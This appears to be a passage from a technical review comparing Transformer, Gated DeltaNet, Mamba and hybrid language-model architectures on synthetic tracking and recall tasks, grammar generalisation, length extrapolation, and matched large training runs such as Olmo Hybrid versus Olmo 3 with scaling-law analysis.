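| Recall, 32 bits | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Recall, 128 bits | 96 | 68 | 100 | 67 | 100 |
| State-based recall, 4 | 82 | 100 | 100 | 77 | 86 |
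| State-based recall, 32 | 74 | 100 | 100 | 64 | 69 |
| State-based recall, 128 | 54 | 64 | 100 | 57 | 57 |

Each pure network failed on the task that is hard for it in theory, while the hybrid with negative eigenvalues answered every question correctly at every length. One attention layer out of four was enough to recall 128 bits. Negative eigenvalues barely affected recall, but tracking depended on them. Without them, the hybrid's accuracy at length 128 fell to 36% on tracking and 57% on state-based recall.

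Both networks failed on much smaller problems than the theorems rule out. The Transformer got only 51% right after four updates and 28% after eight, although four layers could in principle handle about that many by merging updates in pairs. The GDN network missed a third of the answers with 128 bits, although each of its layers has a state of at least 16,384 numbers. In both cases, a solution probably exists that training did not find. The GDN network's errors began at 64 bits, which is also the number of entries in each of its keys, so interference between keys is a plausible cause, though its four heads could in principle divide the bits among them.

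The table also shows only each architecture's best run, meaning the one with the highest accuracy at the greatest length. Merrill and colleagues chose it from ten sampled combinations of learning rate and schedule for recall and tracking, and from four combinations with five random starts each for state-based recall. The results therefore show what each network can learn with tuning, but not how often it does. On tracking, this method may understate the Transformer's ability. Its best run at 128 updates was close to guessing, so a run that did better on short programs could have been passed over by chance. Each percentage comes from 256 questions and has a standard error of up to three points, so the 54% and 57% in the last row are effectively equal.

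### Learning to track from code

The training programs for tracking contained extra lines that revealed part of the state along the way. The method comes from *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, in which Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) studied how much of this help a network needs. Their data imitate an interactive Python session in which commands shuffle five variables and print statements occasionally show a value. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a pretrained Transformer, on sessions of 64 commands. When each command swapped two variables, accuracy fell quickly as reveals went from one per command to one every four commands. When each command could rearrange all five variables, the model failed as soon as any command went without a reveal.

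They then trained three networks of 280 million parameters from scratch: a Transformer, a DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues and a DeltaNet without them. The training sessions had up to 64 commands, with at most eight between reveals. On sessions of 128 commands with 16 between reveals, only the DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues tracked the variables reliably, from all five random starts. The Transformer's failure therefore isn't limited to four-layer networks.

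The successful network also used the mechanism that theory predicts. One head, in layer 12, had learned to almost always set its erase strength to the value that gives an exact swap. When Siems and colleagues restricted this head to eigenvalues of zero or more, accuracy dropped sharply. Doing the same to any other head in that layer had no effect.

Real programs are harder to follow because the text does not always show what happened. For example, a program might swap two variables only if a random number is below one half. A model then has to track a probability for each possible state, and Siems and colleagues show that linear recurrent layers can be worse at this than older nonlinear ones. Suppose a layer stores the probabilities of "original order" and "swapped", starting at (1, 0). After the random swap they are (½, ½). If a print statement then shows that the variables are in their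 original order, the probabilities should return to (1, 0). A linear update can set the excluded entry to zero, which gives (½, 0), but it can't divide by the total to restore the 1. Each repetition halves the remaining number, leaving about 10⁻¹⁵ after 50 repetitions. A nonlinear RNN can avoid this by rescaling its state at every step.

### Recall and in-context learning

Researchers had found the weakness in recall before Gated DeltaNet existed, and Merrill and colleagues cite three papers from 2024. Jelassi and colleagues found Transformers better than state-space models at copying. Arora and colleagues attributed most of the extra loss of linear recurrent models to poor recall from the preceding text. Akyürek and colleagues found Transformers better than pure recurrent models at in-context learning, which means learning a task or pattern from the prompt without changing the weights. Recall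 was probably the reason for that difference too.

Later recurrent layers made more progress on tracking than on recall. The GDN networks in the Olmo Hybrid tests could follow 128 updates but could not reliably recall one of 128 bits. Adding an attention layer removed the recall errors. Merrill and colleagues did not test older layers on these tasks, so their results do not show how much GDN's overwriting improves recall over, say, Mamba.

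Cooper and colleagues ran similar tests with Mamba and attention layers. In selective copying, the most recent number determines which token to copy. A network with one Mamba layer followed by one attention layer reached perfect accuracy on this task with about 2,000 parameters, while pure Mamba and pure attention networks reached only about 90% with six times as many. With the layers reversed, the mixed network did no better than the pure ones. The order matters here because attention cannot look up the right token until the Mamba layer has supplied the number, although either order works in theory for state-based recall.

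Associative recall, a task from Arora and colleagues' earlier work, tests lookup more directly. In the version with several keys, the last few tokens have occurred earlier in the text, and the model must give the token that followed them there. Pure Mamba networks did poorly. Both Transformers and hybrids could learn the task, but hybrids reached 60% accuracy with about a sixth of the parameters that Transformers needed. However, most of the Transformers in these experiments had windowed attention, so they could not attend to the whole text. Cooper and colleagues used full attention in a simpler test, where the model must give the token after a marker. The Transformer still needed more parameters than Mamba or the hybrid, but all these networks were very small.

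In-context learning does not always require exact recall. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) studies sequences from Markov chains, in which the next symbol depends only on the last few symbols. The number of symbols it depends on is the chain's order. To predict well, a model has to estimate the chain's probabilities from the sequence so far, and the best estimate uses smoothed counts. For example, if a sequence contains only *a* and *b*, and *b* has followed *a* three times out of four, the raw frequency is 75%. Adding one to each count gives 4/6, or 67%. A single Mamba layer learned this kind of estimate for chains of every order. A fixed-size state suits the task because the counts take up little space.

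*How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* (2025) proves that a one-layer Mamba model can generalise even when the share of outliers among the examples in its prompt approaches 100%. The corresponding guarantee for one layer of linear attention covers only shares up to one half. Both results give sufficient conditions, so linear attention may tolerate more outliers than its guarantee covers. The comparison does not include softmax attention. Whether recurrent models are worse at in-context learning probably depends on how much of the task is exact lookup.

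### Hierarchical and linear grammar rules

To turn "The dog that can't swim will bark" into a question, an English speaker moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front: "Will the dog that can't swim bark?" This rule is hierarchical because it depends on sentence structure. Someone who had only seen questions made from simple sentences such as "The dog will bark" could also learn a linear rule, "move the first auxiliary", which gives "Can't the dog that swim will bark?" McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained networks on questions that fit both rules and tested them on sentences where the rules give different results. They used LSTMs, simpler recurrent networks and gated recurrent units (GRUs), which are close relatives of the LSTM, but not Transformers.

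Small design choices had large effects. With attention that depends only on position, the median GRU chose the main-clause auxiliary 78% of the time and the median LSTM only 5%. One difference is that a GRU keeps the numbers in its state between −1 and 1. Adding this limit to the LSTM raised its score to 43%, and removing it from the GRU lowered the GRU's score to 54%.

These preferences did not carry over to another grammar task. When changing past-tense verbs to the present, all the ordinary recurrent networks made the verb agree with the nearest noun instead of the subject at least 95% of the time. Only a network built around the correct parse tree of each sentence followed the hierarchical rule in both tasks. The results for questions therefore do not show that GRUs have a general preference for hierarchical rules.

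*Transformers Generalize Linearly* (Petty and Frank, 2021) added three-layer Transformers to the comparison. On the question task, the median Transformer chose the main-clause auxiliary in 0.03% of cases, while GRUs with one type of attention did so in 32.9%. In another task, the networks had to identify whom "herself" refers to in sentences such as "The girl near the queen sees herself". LSTMs without attention chose the girl in a median of 65.8% of cases, while Transformers almost always chose the queen. Every architecture followed the linear rule on the tasks about verb tense and placing "not".

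Later work found that this depends on how long training lasts. Petty and Frank used early stopping, which ends training when performance on held-out data of the same kind stops improving. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023) continued training beyond that point and found that Transformers could switch from the linear to the hierarchical rule long after their accuracy on ordinary test sentences had levelled off. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) examined whether the training objective explains hierarchical generalisation, since the Transformer has no built-in preference for it. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) emphasises the mix of sentences in the training data instead.

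Chance also plays a large part. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained Transformers of three to six layers on question formation for 600,000 steps. The results were bimodal, meaning runs tended to end up near one of two outcomes instead of spreading around an average. A median can then be misleading, because the median run fails if 45% of runs learn the hierarchical rule and succeeds if 55% do.

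The finding that Transformers generalise linearly therefore applies to one training recipe. Training also stopped early for the LSTMs and GRUs in the same comparison, so their scores may have the same limitation. No published study seems to have run these grammar tests on Mamba or DeltaNet.

### Generalising from hidden states

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) included Mamba and Mamba-2 in a test of inductive bias. In one task, a marker starts at the first of up to five positions on a line, and each token moves it left or right or leaves it in place. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right" both end at position 2. After training each network to predict the next move, the researchers gave every position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the network on a few sequences labelled by their final position. A network that has learned to track positions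 should give the same label to all sequences that end in the same place.

They repeated this with many random labellings and calculated two scores, where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. The "same" score measures whether a network treats sequences with the same hidden state alike, and the "different" score measures whether it tells different states apart. They also ran the test on the board game Othello, where the hidden state is the position of all the pieces. Each score has an uncertainty of about 0.02 to 0.03.

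| Network | Line, same | Line, different | Othello, same | Othello, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Simple RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

On the line, the Transformer had the lowest scores, as it did with fewer positions. The LSTM did best, well ahead of both Mamba models. No model was clearly best in Othello. The Transformer had the highest "same" score but one of the lowest "different" scores, and the LSTM came last on both.

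All the networks predicted legal moves well, with about 90% of top predictions legal in Othello and 100% on the five-position line. But they also shared a bias, tending to treat two different states alike if the same moves were legal in both. Telling such states apart does little to improve next-move prediction, which is all the networks were trained to do. The bias therefore probably comes from the training objective, which all the architectures share, and not from the token mixer.

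### Longer inputs

Another way to find out which rule a network has learned is to train it on short inputs and test it on longer ones. Siems and colleagues cite earlier studies of this kind, including one by Delétang and colleagues (2022) that found sharp differences between architectures. Siems and colleagues extended this work to a current layer, DeltaNet, and their network worked on sessions twice as long as any in training. GDN did the same in the Olmo Hybrid tests, where models were trained on up to 64 updates and tested on 128.

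Hybrids can also extrapolate better than Transformers on recall tasks. Cooper and colleagues trained models of around 100 million parameters on sequences of 20 to 50 tokens, using a harder form of associative recall in which the key is written in binary. The hybrid and the Transformer were within two percentage points of each other on short sequences, but the hybrid led by about ten points on longer ones. Every model lost accuracy as the sequences got longer.

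Applying the same update at every step does not guarantee that a recurrent layer will extrapolate. Suppose the correct rule halves the weight with each step back, so the last three inputs get weights of 1, ½ and ¼, and all training sequences have three tokens. The fourth-last input should get a weight of ⅛, but no training example depends on it. A layer with a large enough state could give that input a weight of 100 and still fit the training data perfectly. If training tends to produce ⅛, the reason must be the way the network learns.

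When several solutions fit the training sequences, gradient descent usually finds one that extrapolates to longer sequences. *On the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Temporal Extrapolation* (2022) demonstrates this for linear RNNs trained on five-step sequences. *Learning Low Dimensional State Spaces with Overparameterized Recurrent Neural Nets* (2022) links the effect to gradient descent's tendency to use only a few of the numbers available in the RNN's state. If a small system generated the data, a solution with a small state is likely to continue the sequences correctly. Some nonlinear RNNs behaved the same way in the experiments.

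*The Implicit Bias of Structured State Space Models Can Be Poisoned* (Slutzky, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) explains how this happens and when it fails. Each state number has a decay factor, which starts close to zero. For typical training data, a factor changes slowly while it is near zero and quickly once it passes a threshold. One factor therefore starts changing quickly before the others do. If it is enough to fit the data, the rest stay near zero, and the layer uses only a small part of its state.

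This process depends on the second-to-last token of the training sequences. The layer multiplies that token by the decay factor exactly once, so a large value there pushes every factor away from zero from the start, and many of them grow together. Slutzky and colleagues prove that adding such sequences to the training data can stop the model from extrapolating, even when their labels are correct. In their experiments, a small number of these sequences was enough to cause this, and an S4 network trained to classify images failed in similar ways.

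Most of this theory concerns layers with fixed decay, as in S4. Mamba computes its decay from each token, which makes it harder to analyse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics* (2026) studies one Mamba block followed by a small feed-forward network, trained on two kinds of structured data. It proves that the network generalises under certain conditions, and that it learns faster when the relevant tokens carry a stronger signal and the noise is lower. The paper does not compare Mamba with attention, so it does not show which has the more useful bias.

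### Tuning, chance and the choice of task

Results on artificial tasks can depend on training choices unrelated to the architecture. In the Olmo Hybrid tests of state-based recall, every architecture failed at a learning rate of 0.001, so Merrill and colleagues used lower rates. To help the networks learn, they also trained on progressively longer programs and left out the intermediate reveals in a fifth of the examples, but a different curriculum could help one architecture more than another. On plain tracking, the programs grew longer on a fixed schedule, whether or not the network had mastered the shorter ones. This may partly explain why the Transformer did so badly even with four updates.

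Random starting weights matter as well. McCoy and colleagues found that simple recurrent networks with one type of attention scored from 17% to 90% on questions when only the random seed differed. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), which tests whether Mamba, Transformers, LSTMs and GRUs can handle longer inputs, reports the best of two runs for most experiments. For the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, results varied so much that it used ten runs for Mamba and the Transformer Pythia, but three for other architectures. If every architecture had a 20% chance of success on each run, at least one of ten runs would succeed 89% of the time, but at least one of three would succeed only 49% of the time.

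The choice of training data can also change the ranking. Cooper and colleagues varied the share of binary digits in the training sequences for their binary-key task, while keeping it at 20% in the test. With a 30% share in training, Mamba scored 17%, the Transformer 64% and the hybrid 74%. With a 90% share, Mamba scored 86%, the hybrid 80% and the Transformer 61%.

Many of the tasks also come directly from the theorems, so they were likely to reveal differences between the architectures, and results on them are weak evidence of how the models handle ordinary text. Siems and colleagues note that recurrent layers with better state tracking have so far brought only modest gains in evaluations of language models. They suggest that the tests are too clean, because an artificial program shows every update, while real code often depends on random choices, outside data or functions whose code is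 not in the model's input.

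## Large training runs that change only the architecture

Artificial tasks show what an architecture can learn. To measure how much that matters for ordinary text, researchers train two language models on the same text with the same recipe and change only the token mixer. Such matched runs are rare at large scale because each comparison takes a second full training run. Ai2 did this by comparing Olmo Hybrid with its earlier Transformer, Olmo 3 7B, and published the training code and logs.

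### Olmo Hybrid against Olmo 3

Ai2 first compared hybrids and Transformers with 1 billion parameters, then checked at 7 billion that the hybrid still needed fewer tokens. For the full run, it pretrained Olmo Hybrid on 5.5 trillion tokens, compared with 5.9 trillion for Olmo 3 7B.

Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's loss on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with 35% fewer training tokens, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with 49% fewer. On six other benchmarks, the reduction ranged from 19% to 58%. In its newsletter, Ai2 (2026) described this as roughly twofold data efficiency, which is the MMLU figure. The Common Crawl figure corresponds to a factor of 1.5, and the smallest benchmark reduction to 1.2.

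Averaged over 11 held-out collections of text, the loss was 2.14 for Olmo Hybrid and 2.17 for Olmo 3, so the hybrid gave the correct next token about 3% more probability on a typical prediction. A user might not notice this difference of 0.03, but it is larger than the improvement expected from doubling the data this late in training. According to the scaling law that Merrill and colleagues fitted to their Transformers, doubling Olmo 3's data would lower its loss by only about 0.02.

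The benchmark scores were mixed after pretraining and better after mid-training, a further stage on curated data. The table gives the scores as percentages. MMLU Pro is a harder version of MMLU, BBH is a set of reasoning puzzles, LBPP tests programming, and DeepMind Math consists of generated maths problems. Ai2 had not used these four benchmarks while developing Olmo 3.

| Benchmark | Olmo 3, pretrained | Hybrid, pretrained | Olmo 3, mid-trained | Hybrid, mid-trained |
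|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Multiple choice, science | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Multiple choice, other | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| General question answering | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |
| MMLU Pro | 31.2 | 35.7 | 36.6 | 43.1 |
| BBH | 48.6 | 52.2 | 65.9 | 68.6 |
| LBPP | 6.3 | 2.9 | 17.8 | 17.7 |
| DeepMind Math | 15.7 | 13.2 | 23.8 | 23.7 |

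The theory predicts a different pattern. Merrill and colleagues use code execution as their main example of what a hybrid can do and a Transformer cannot. Yet the hybrid did worse than the Transformer on code after pretraining, and after mid-training it was less than a point ahead on the main code tests and level on LBPP. The largest gains came on multiple-choice questions about facts, which mostly require neither tracking a state nor looking something up in the preceding text.

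The hybrid clearly outperformed Olmo 3 on long texts. On the RULER tasks at 64K tokens, it scored 76.9 with YaRN and 85.0 with DroPE, against 70.9 for Olmo 3 with YaRN. About 6 points of the 14-point gap came with the change of layers, and about 8 with the switch from YaRN to DroPE. At 4K tokens Olmo 3 scored higher, with 95.8 against 92.8 for the hybrid with YaRN. Three quarters of Olmo 3's layers use sliding-window attention, so it is a weaker baseline on long texts than a Transformer with full attention throughout.

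The hybrid's lead was less consistent after post-training. Merrill and colleagues put it through part of the Olmo 3 procedure with few changes. After training on long reasoning traces, it led Olmo 3 on MMLU by 80.5 to 74.9 but trailed on the maths competition AIME 2024 by 66.2 to 69.6. After the last stage, which trained both models to prefer better answers over worse ones, the hybrid scored 10.1 on AIME 2024 against 23.5 for Olmo 3, and 57.3 on BBH against 69.3. However, it won 56.3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a test of chat answers, against 43.3% for Olmo 3. Merrill and colleagues expect training data adapted to the hybrid to help.

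Some of the shortfall may come from software. The hybrid's scores dropped sharply unless Merrill and colleagues switched off a common compiler optimisation or stored the recurrent state with 32 bits per number. They suspect that rounding errors build up as the layer repeatedly updates its state, which does not happen with a cache of fixed keys and values.

### What else differed between the two models

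Merrill and colleagues call the comparison "largely clean", and their appendix lists the exceptions. The hybrid was trained on an improved data mixture that Ai2 had made for the larger Olmo 3 32B. A preliminary run on the old mixture showed similar trends early in training but was not completed. The learning rate followed a smooth curve instead of Olmo 3's hand-made schedule. In mid-training, Ai2 doubled the batch size, the number of tokens processed per weight update.

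The hybrid also has slightly different dimensions, because a GDN layer has more weights than an attention layer of the same width. With Olmo 3's 32 heads, the hybrid would have had 7.7 billion parameters and trained about 4% more slowly. Ai2 removed two heads, which narrowed the token vectors from 4,096 to 3,840 numbers. This cut the hybrid to 7.0 billion parameters, close to Olmo 3, and made training about 2% faster than Olmo 3's.

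Olmo Hybrid also trained more steadily than Olmo 3. Merrill and colleagues counted how often the size of the gradient jumped at least six standard deviations away from its recent average. These spikes became more frequent as Olmo 3 trained but stayed rare in Olmo Hybrid. Ai2 wrote in its announcement that the gains seemed to come from the architecture itself and not from the way training went, but the paper lists steadier training among the possible causes. The architecture could well be what makes training steadier, but gains from steadier training would come from easier optimisation and would not show that the model can compute anything new.

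### The scaling-law study

To remove the remaining differences, Merrill and colleagues trained smaller models under identical conditions, with the same data and optimiser settings throughout. They compared a Transformer, a pure GDN model and a hybrid with one attention layer in four, each at seven sizes from about 60 million to 1 billion parameters. From each training run they took five measurements, at 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 tokens per parameter, and before each one they let the learning rate fall to zero on a branch of the run. This gave 35 measurements per architecture, to which they fitted a scaling law:

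$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third the loss due to limited data. A lower *B* means that models with that architecture learn more from each token.

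With all five coefficients free, many combinations fit the measurements about equally well. The 95% interval for the Transformer's *B* runs from 30 to 495, and the best estimates are close, at 83.5 for the Transformer and 81.7 for the hybrid. Merrill and colleagues therefore also fitted the law with both exponents fixed at 0.22. This gives a *B* of 94.9 for the Transformer (interval about 89 to 102) and 83.7 for the hybrid (about 80 to 87), and the intervals do not overlap.

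A 12% lower *B* implies a larger saving in tokens, because the exponent is small. For the data term to be equal, the Transformer needs (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8 times as many tokens as the hybrid. But the fit with fixed exponents also gives the Transformer a lower *E*, 1.55 against 1.58. With 1 billion parameters and 160 billion tokens the formula gives

- Transformer: 1.55 + 0.70 + 0.33 = 2.57
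- Hybrid: 1.58 + 0.68 + 0.29 = 2.55

At the size of Olmo Hybrid, 7 billion parameters and 5.5 trillion tokens, the data terms shrink to 0.15 and 0.13. The fit with a clear difference in *B* then predicts a loss of about 2.15 for both models, but the actual gap was 0.03. The fit with free exponents predicts 2.16 and 2.14, close to the actual 2.17 and 2.14, but it hardly separates the two values of *B*. The study gives good evidence that the hybrid has a lower loss at the sizes tested, but weak evidence that the data coefficient is the reason.

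Merrill and colleagues used the free fit to estimate how many tokens each architecture needs to reach a loss of 2.474, the lowest in the study:

| Parameters | Transformer, billion tokens | Hybrid, billion tokens | Saving | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 776.5 | 587.1 | 1.32× | 0.67–4.02 |
| 3 billion | 90.0 | 57.2 | 1.57× | 1.11–2.50 |
| 7 billion | 35.1 | 20.9 | 1.68× | 0.91–3.47 |
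| 70 billion | 9.0 | 4.8 | 1.89× | 0.71–5.81 |

The headline saving of 1.3 to 1.9 times, which grows with model size, comes from this calculation. Only the interval at 3 billion parameters excludes a ratio of 1, which would mean no saving. The target is also very easy for a large model to reach. A 70-billion-parameter Transformer would reach it after 9 billion tokens, about one token for every eight parameters, whereas Olmo 3 7B was trained on more than 800 tokens per parameter. The larger savings in the table therefore apply to extremely short training runs.

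The comparison at equal amounts of computation is more useful. At 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, the fitted laws give a loss of 2.78 for the best Transformer and 2.71 for the best hybrid, with an interval for the difference of −0.10 to −0.04. At 10²² operations, beyond the largest runs in the study, the losses are 2.308 and 2.267, and the interval of −0.14 to +0.06 includes zero, so the scaling laws alone cannot show that the hybrid keeps its lead. Training Olmo Hybrid took about 2.6 × 10²³ operations, and its result is better evidence on this question than the extrapolation.

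The pure GDN model, which has no attention layers, also had a lower average loss than the Transformer at equal computation, though usually by a smaller margin than the hybrid. However, GDN-type layers fail on recall tasks.

### Layer type, ratio and placement

Merrill and colleagues used the same set-up to choose Olmo Hybrid's design. They scored each model in bits per byte on easy maths, code and question-answering tasks. Bits per byte is the model's loss on the text, adjusted for the text's length, so lower is better. The table gives average scores at four of the seven nominal sizes, and the actual number of parameters at the largest.

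| Architecture | Parameters at "1B", millions | 60M | 370M | 760M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1,279 | 1.155 | 0.839 | 0.747 | 0.682 |
| GDN only | 1,549 | 1.080 | 0.795 | 0.722 | 0.677 |
| Mamba-2 only | 1,423 | 1.146 | 0.843 | 0.750 | 0.718 |
| GDN and attention, 1:1 | 1,414 | 1.093 | 0.804 | 0.724 | 0.674 |
| GDN and attention, 3:1 | 1,482 | 1.077 | 0.799 | 0.717 | 0.669 |
| GDN and attention, 7:1 | 1,516 | 1.082 | 0.803 | 0.721 | 0.675 |
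| Mamba-2 and attention, 3:1 | 1,387 | 1.130 | 0.828 | 0.732 | 0.698 |
| GDN and attention, 3:1, attention in the middle | 1,465 | 1.087 | 0.800 | 0.721 | 0.672 |

The type of recurrent layer mattered most. GDN beat Mamba-2 at every size, both alone and in a hybrid. The Mamba-2 hybrid beat the Transformer at most sizes but fell behind it at the largest.

The share of attention layers mattered less. The hybrid was no better with attention in half its layers than in a quarter, and at the largest size it was slightly worse. One attention layer in eight did well in small models and slightly less well in larger ones. Spreading the attention layers evenly was a little better than placing them in the middle of the stack, by 0.003 at the largest size. Merrill and colleagues suggest that even spacing lets every part of the network use the whole text, and that alternating layer types more often may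 add expressivity. Each score comes from one training run, so gaps this small may be noise.

Merrill and colleagues gave all models of one nominal size the same depth, width and number of heads, which leaves the GDN models with more parameters than the Transformer. The 3:1 hybrid has 16% more at the largest size and 41% more at 370M. A rough correction for this difference, made by interpolating between the Transformer's scores, removes most of the hybrid's lead on these tasks at the larger sizes. At the 760M size, where the hybrid has 948 million parameters, a Transformer with the same number would score about 0.719, against 0.717 for the hybrid. At the 600M size, where the hybrid has 722 million, the Transformer would score about 0.752, against 0.754 for the hybrid.

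The scaling laws do not have this problem, because Merrill and colleagues fitted them to the actual parameter counts. Most of the gap between the GDN and Mamba-2 hybrids at the largest size also remains after the correction, since the two differ by only 7% in parameters there. The 7-billion-parameter models are well matched too. But the benchmark scores in the table are not independent evidence that mixing in recurrent layers makes a model better for its size.

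### The argument that expressivity improves scaling

Merrill and colleagues also propose an explanation of why a model that can follow swaps should learn general knowledge from less data. It builds on the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues (2023), which explains why loss falls smoothly with more data even if a language model learns each skill abruptly.

The quantization model assumes that language modelling consists of many separate skills and that predicting each token requires exactly one. Skill number *k* occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/*k*^(α+1), so a few skills are common and most are rare. The language model learns a skill after seeing *T* tokens that need it, and its loss on such tokens then drops by Δ. After *D* tokens it has learned every skill with a frequency above *T*/*D*. The number of learned skills therefore grows as (*D*/*T*)^(1/(α+1)), and the loss due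 to the unlearned ones shrinks as (*D*/*T*)^(−α/(α+1)). With α = 0.28, the last exponent is −0.22, which matches the fitted scaling law. Doubling the data then increases the number of learned skills by 72%, but the new skills are so rare that the loss due to unlearned skills falls by only 14%.

Merrill and colleagues add three assumptions:

1. An architecture can express any given skill with probability 1 − ε, regardless of how common the skill is. A more expressive architecture has a smaller ε.
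2. Learning an expressible skill lowers the loss on its tokens by Δ. Learning an inexpressible one lowers it by Δ′, which is at most Δ.
3. An expressible skill takes *C* parameters and *T* examples. An inexpressible skill takes *C′* and *T′*, which are at least as large.

The third assumption rests on the idea that a network can memorise common cases to approximate a skill it cannot express. A Transformer with no general method for following swaps could still store the results of frequent short sequences, but memorising these results takes more examples than learning a rule.

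From these assumptions they derive a scaling law whose exponent, β = α/(α + 1), does not depend on ε, while the data coefficient and the irreducible loss do:

$$B_\epsilon = (1-\epsilon)\,\Delta\,T^{\beta} + \epsilon\,\Delta'\,T'^{\,\beta}, \qquad L_\infty = L_0 - (1-\epsilon)\Delta - \epsilon\Delta'$$

Here *L*₀ is the loss on a token whose skill the language model has not learned. They prove that a smaller ε lowers the loss at every data budget if inexpressible skills are harder to learn or end at a higher loss. It can also speed up the learning of skills that both architectures can express. If each skill takes up fewer parameters, a language model of fixed size can hold more skills.

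Suppose that a hybrid can express every skill, while a Transformer can express only four fifths of them and needs ten times as many examples to learn the rest. With Δ′ = Δ, the Transformer's *B* is 0.8 + 0.2 × 10^0.22 = 1.13 times the hybrid's, which matches the measured ratio of 94.9 to 83.7. A Transformer that cannot express one skill in 20 and needs about 370 times as many examples to learn it would give the same ratio. The measured gap is consistent with the theory but cannot confirm it, because ε and *T′* are unknown and can be adjusted to fit.

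Merrill and colleagues found no clear difference between the architectures in *E* or *A*. This result best fits a version of the theory in which inexpressible skills need more examples, but no more parameters, and reach the same final loss. The hybrid's advantage would then shrink as training data grows, because a Transformer with enough examples would eventually catch up.

The first assumption is the weakest, because the theorems rule out tracking only in texts of unlimited length. The skills that a Transformer cannot express may therefore be very rare in practice, and ε may be too small to matter. Merrill and colleagues warn against reading much into the theory's exact predictions, since they analysed a simplified model of learning and not the training of real networks.

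### Negative eigenvalues made no clear difference

One of their experiments counts against the explanation. Negative eigenvalues let GDN carry out exact swaps, and the hybrid without them failed on long series of updates in the artificial tasks. If the ability to do exact swaps improved scaling, removing it should make a language model worse.

It did not, or at least not consistently. The table compares versions that are otherwise the same, again in bits per byte:

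| Architecture | 60M | 370M | 600M | 760M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3:1 hybrid, with negative eigenvalues | 1.077 | 0.799 | 0.754 | 0.717 | 0.669 |
| 3:1 hybrid, without | 1.086 | 0.828 | 0.757 | 0.714 | 0.667 |
| GDN only, with negative eigenvalues | 1.080 | 0.795 | 0.761 | 0.722 | 0.677 |
| GDN only, without | 1.070 | 0.798 | 0.751 | 0.720 | 0.674 |

At the two largest sizes, both architectures scored slightly better without negative eigenvalues. Negative eigenvalues improved scores by a large margin only in the 370M hybrid.

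Merrill and colleagues acknowledge the potential conflict with their theory and give two possible explanations. GDN may help for a reason unrelated to expressivity, or GDN without negative eigenvalues may still be more expressive than a Transformer in some way that nobody has proved. The second possibility remains open, although Grazzi and colleagues proved that such layers cannot track whether a light switch is on or off in texts of arbitrary length.

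One argument for the theory is that GDN scaled better than Mamba-2, which is in TC⁰ like the Transformer. But GDN and Mamba-2 differ in several ways, including GDN's ability to overwrite one stored value without fading the rest. The eigenvalue test isolates expressivity much better because it changes only a factor of two in one formula, and it showed no gain. The evidence that the hybrid has lower loss is therefore stronger than the evidence that expressivity explains it. Average loss over all text could still hide a gain on the few tokens that require state tracking, and token-by-token comparisons of the two 7B models address that question.

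### Matched tests by other groups

The first large test of this kind came from Nvidia in 2024, when Waleffe and colleagues trained models of 8 billion parameters on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. Their pure Mamba and Mamba-2 models did worse than a Transformer on tasks that involve copying from the text, but adding a few attention layers to Mamba-2 closed the gap. The hybrid matched or beat the Transformer on all 12 standard benchmarks. Merrill and colleagues cite this work as evidence that hybrids are good at copying in practice.

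In 2025 the Kimi Team compared Kimi Linear, which uses Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) in three layers out of four, with a model that used full attention in every layer. Both models had 48 billion parameters, used 3 billion of them for each token, and were trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The team reported that the hybrid was better. This comparison addresses a limitation of the Olmo comparison, where the baseline relied mostly on sliding windows.

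*A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) covered far more designs on a smaller scale, with 72 models of 340 million or 1.5 billion parameters. Increasing the share of attention layers made little difference to ordinary language modelling but greatly improved recall. This agrees with the Olmo ablations, in which even the pure GDN model had a good average score. Average loss is therefore a poor basis for choosing the share of attention layers, because it barely reflects the recall they are meant to provide.

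In each of the three larger tests, at least one hybrid with a minority of attention layers matched or beat a Transformer. Waleffe and colleagues found a Mamba-2 hybrid as good as a Transformer at 8 billion parameters, but in the Olmo ablations a Mamba-2 hybrid fell behind at about 1 billion. The two groups used different data, attention ratios and benchmarks, and no published test separates the effects of these differences.

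In November 2026, Yandex compared two recurrent layers for use in hybrids. In models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, it replaced GDN with KDA and kept one full-attention layer in four. The loss fell by about 0.02, and scores rose by 2 to 6 points in maths and by 5 points on MMLU Pro. The drop in loss is close to the 0.03 gap between Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3, although the two figures come from different data. The choice between two closely related recurrent layers can apparently matter almost as much as the choice between a hybrid and a Transformer. Yandex did not report a full-attention control, so its results do not show whether a hybrid does better than full attention alone.

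Changes to other parts of the model had effects of similar size. Yandex also replaced the plain residual stream with Attention Residuals, which lets each layer take a weighted average of earlier layers' outputs. This lowered the loss by about 0.017 in models of the same size. Attention Residuals does not change how information moves between positions, so the loss can improve without a better token mixer.

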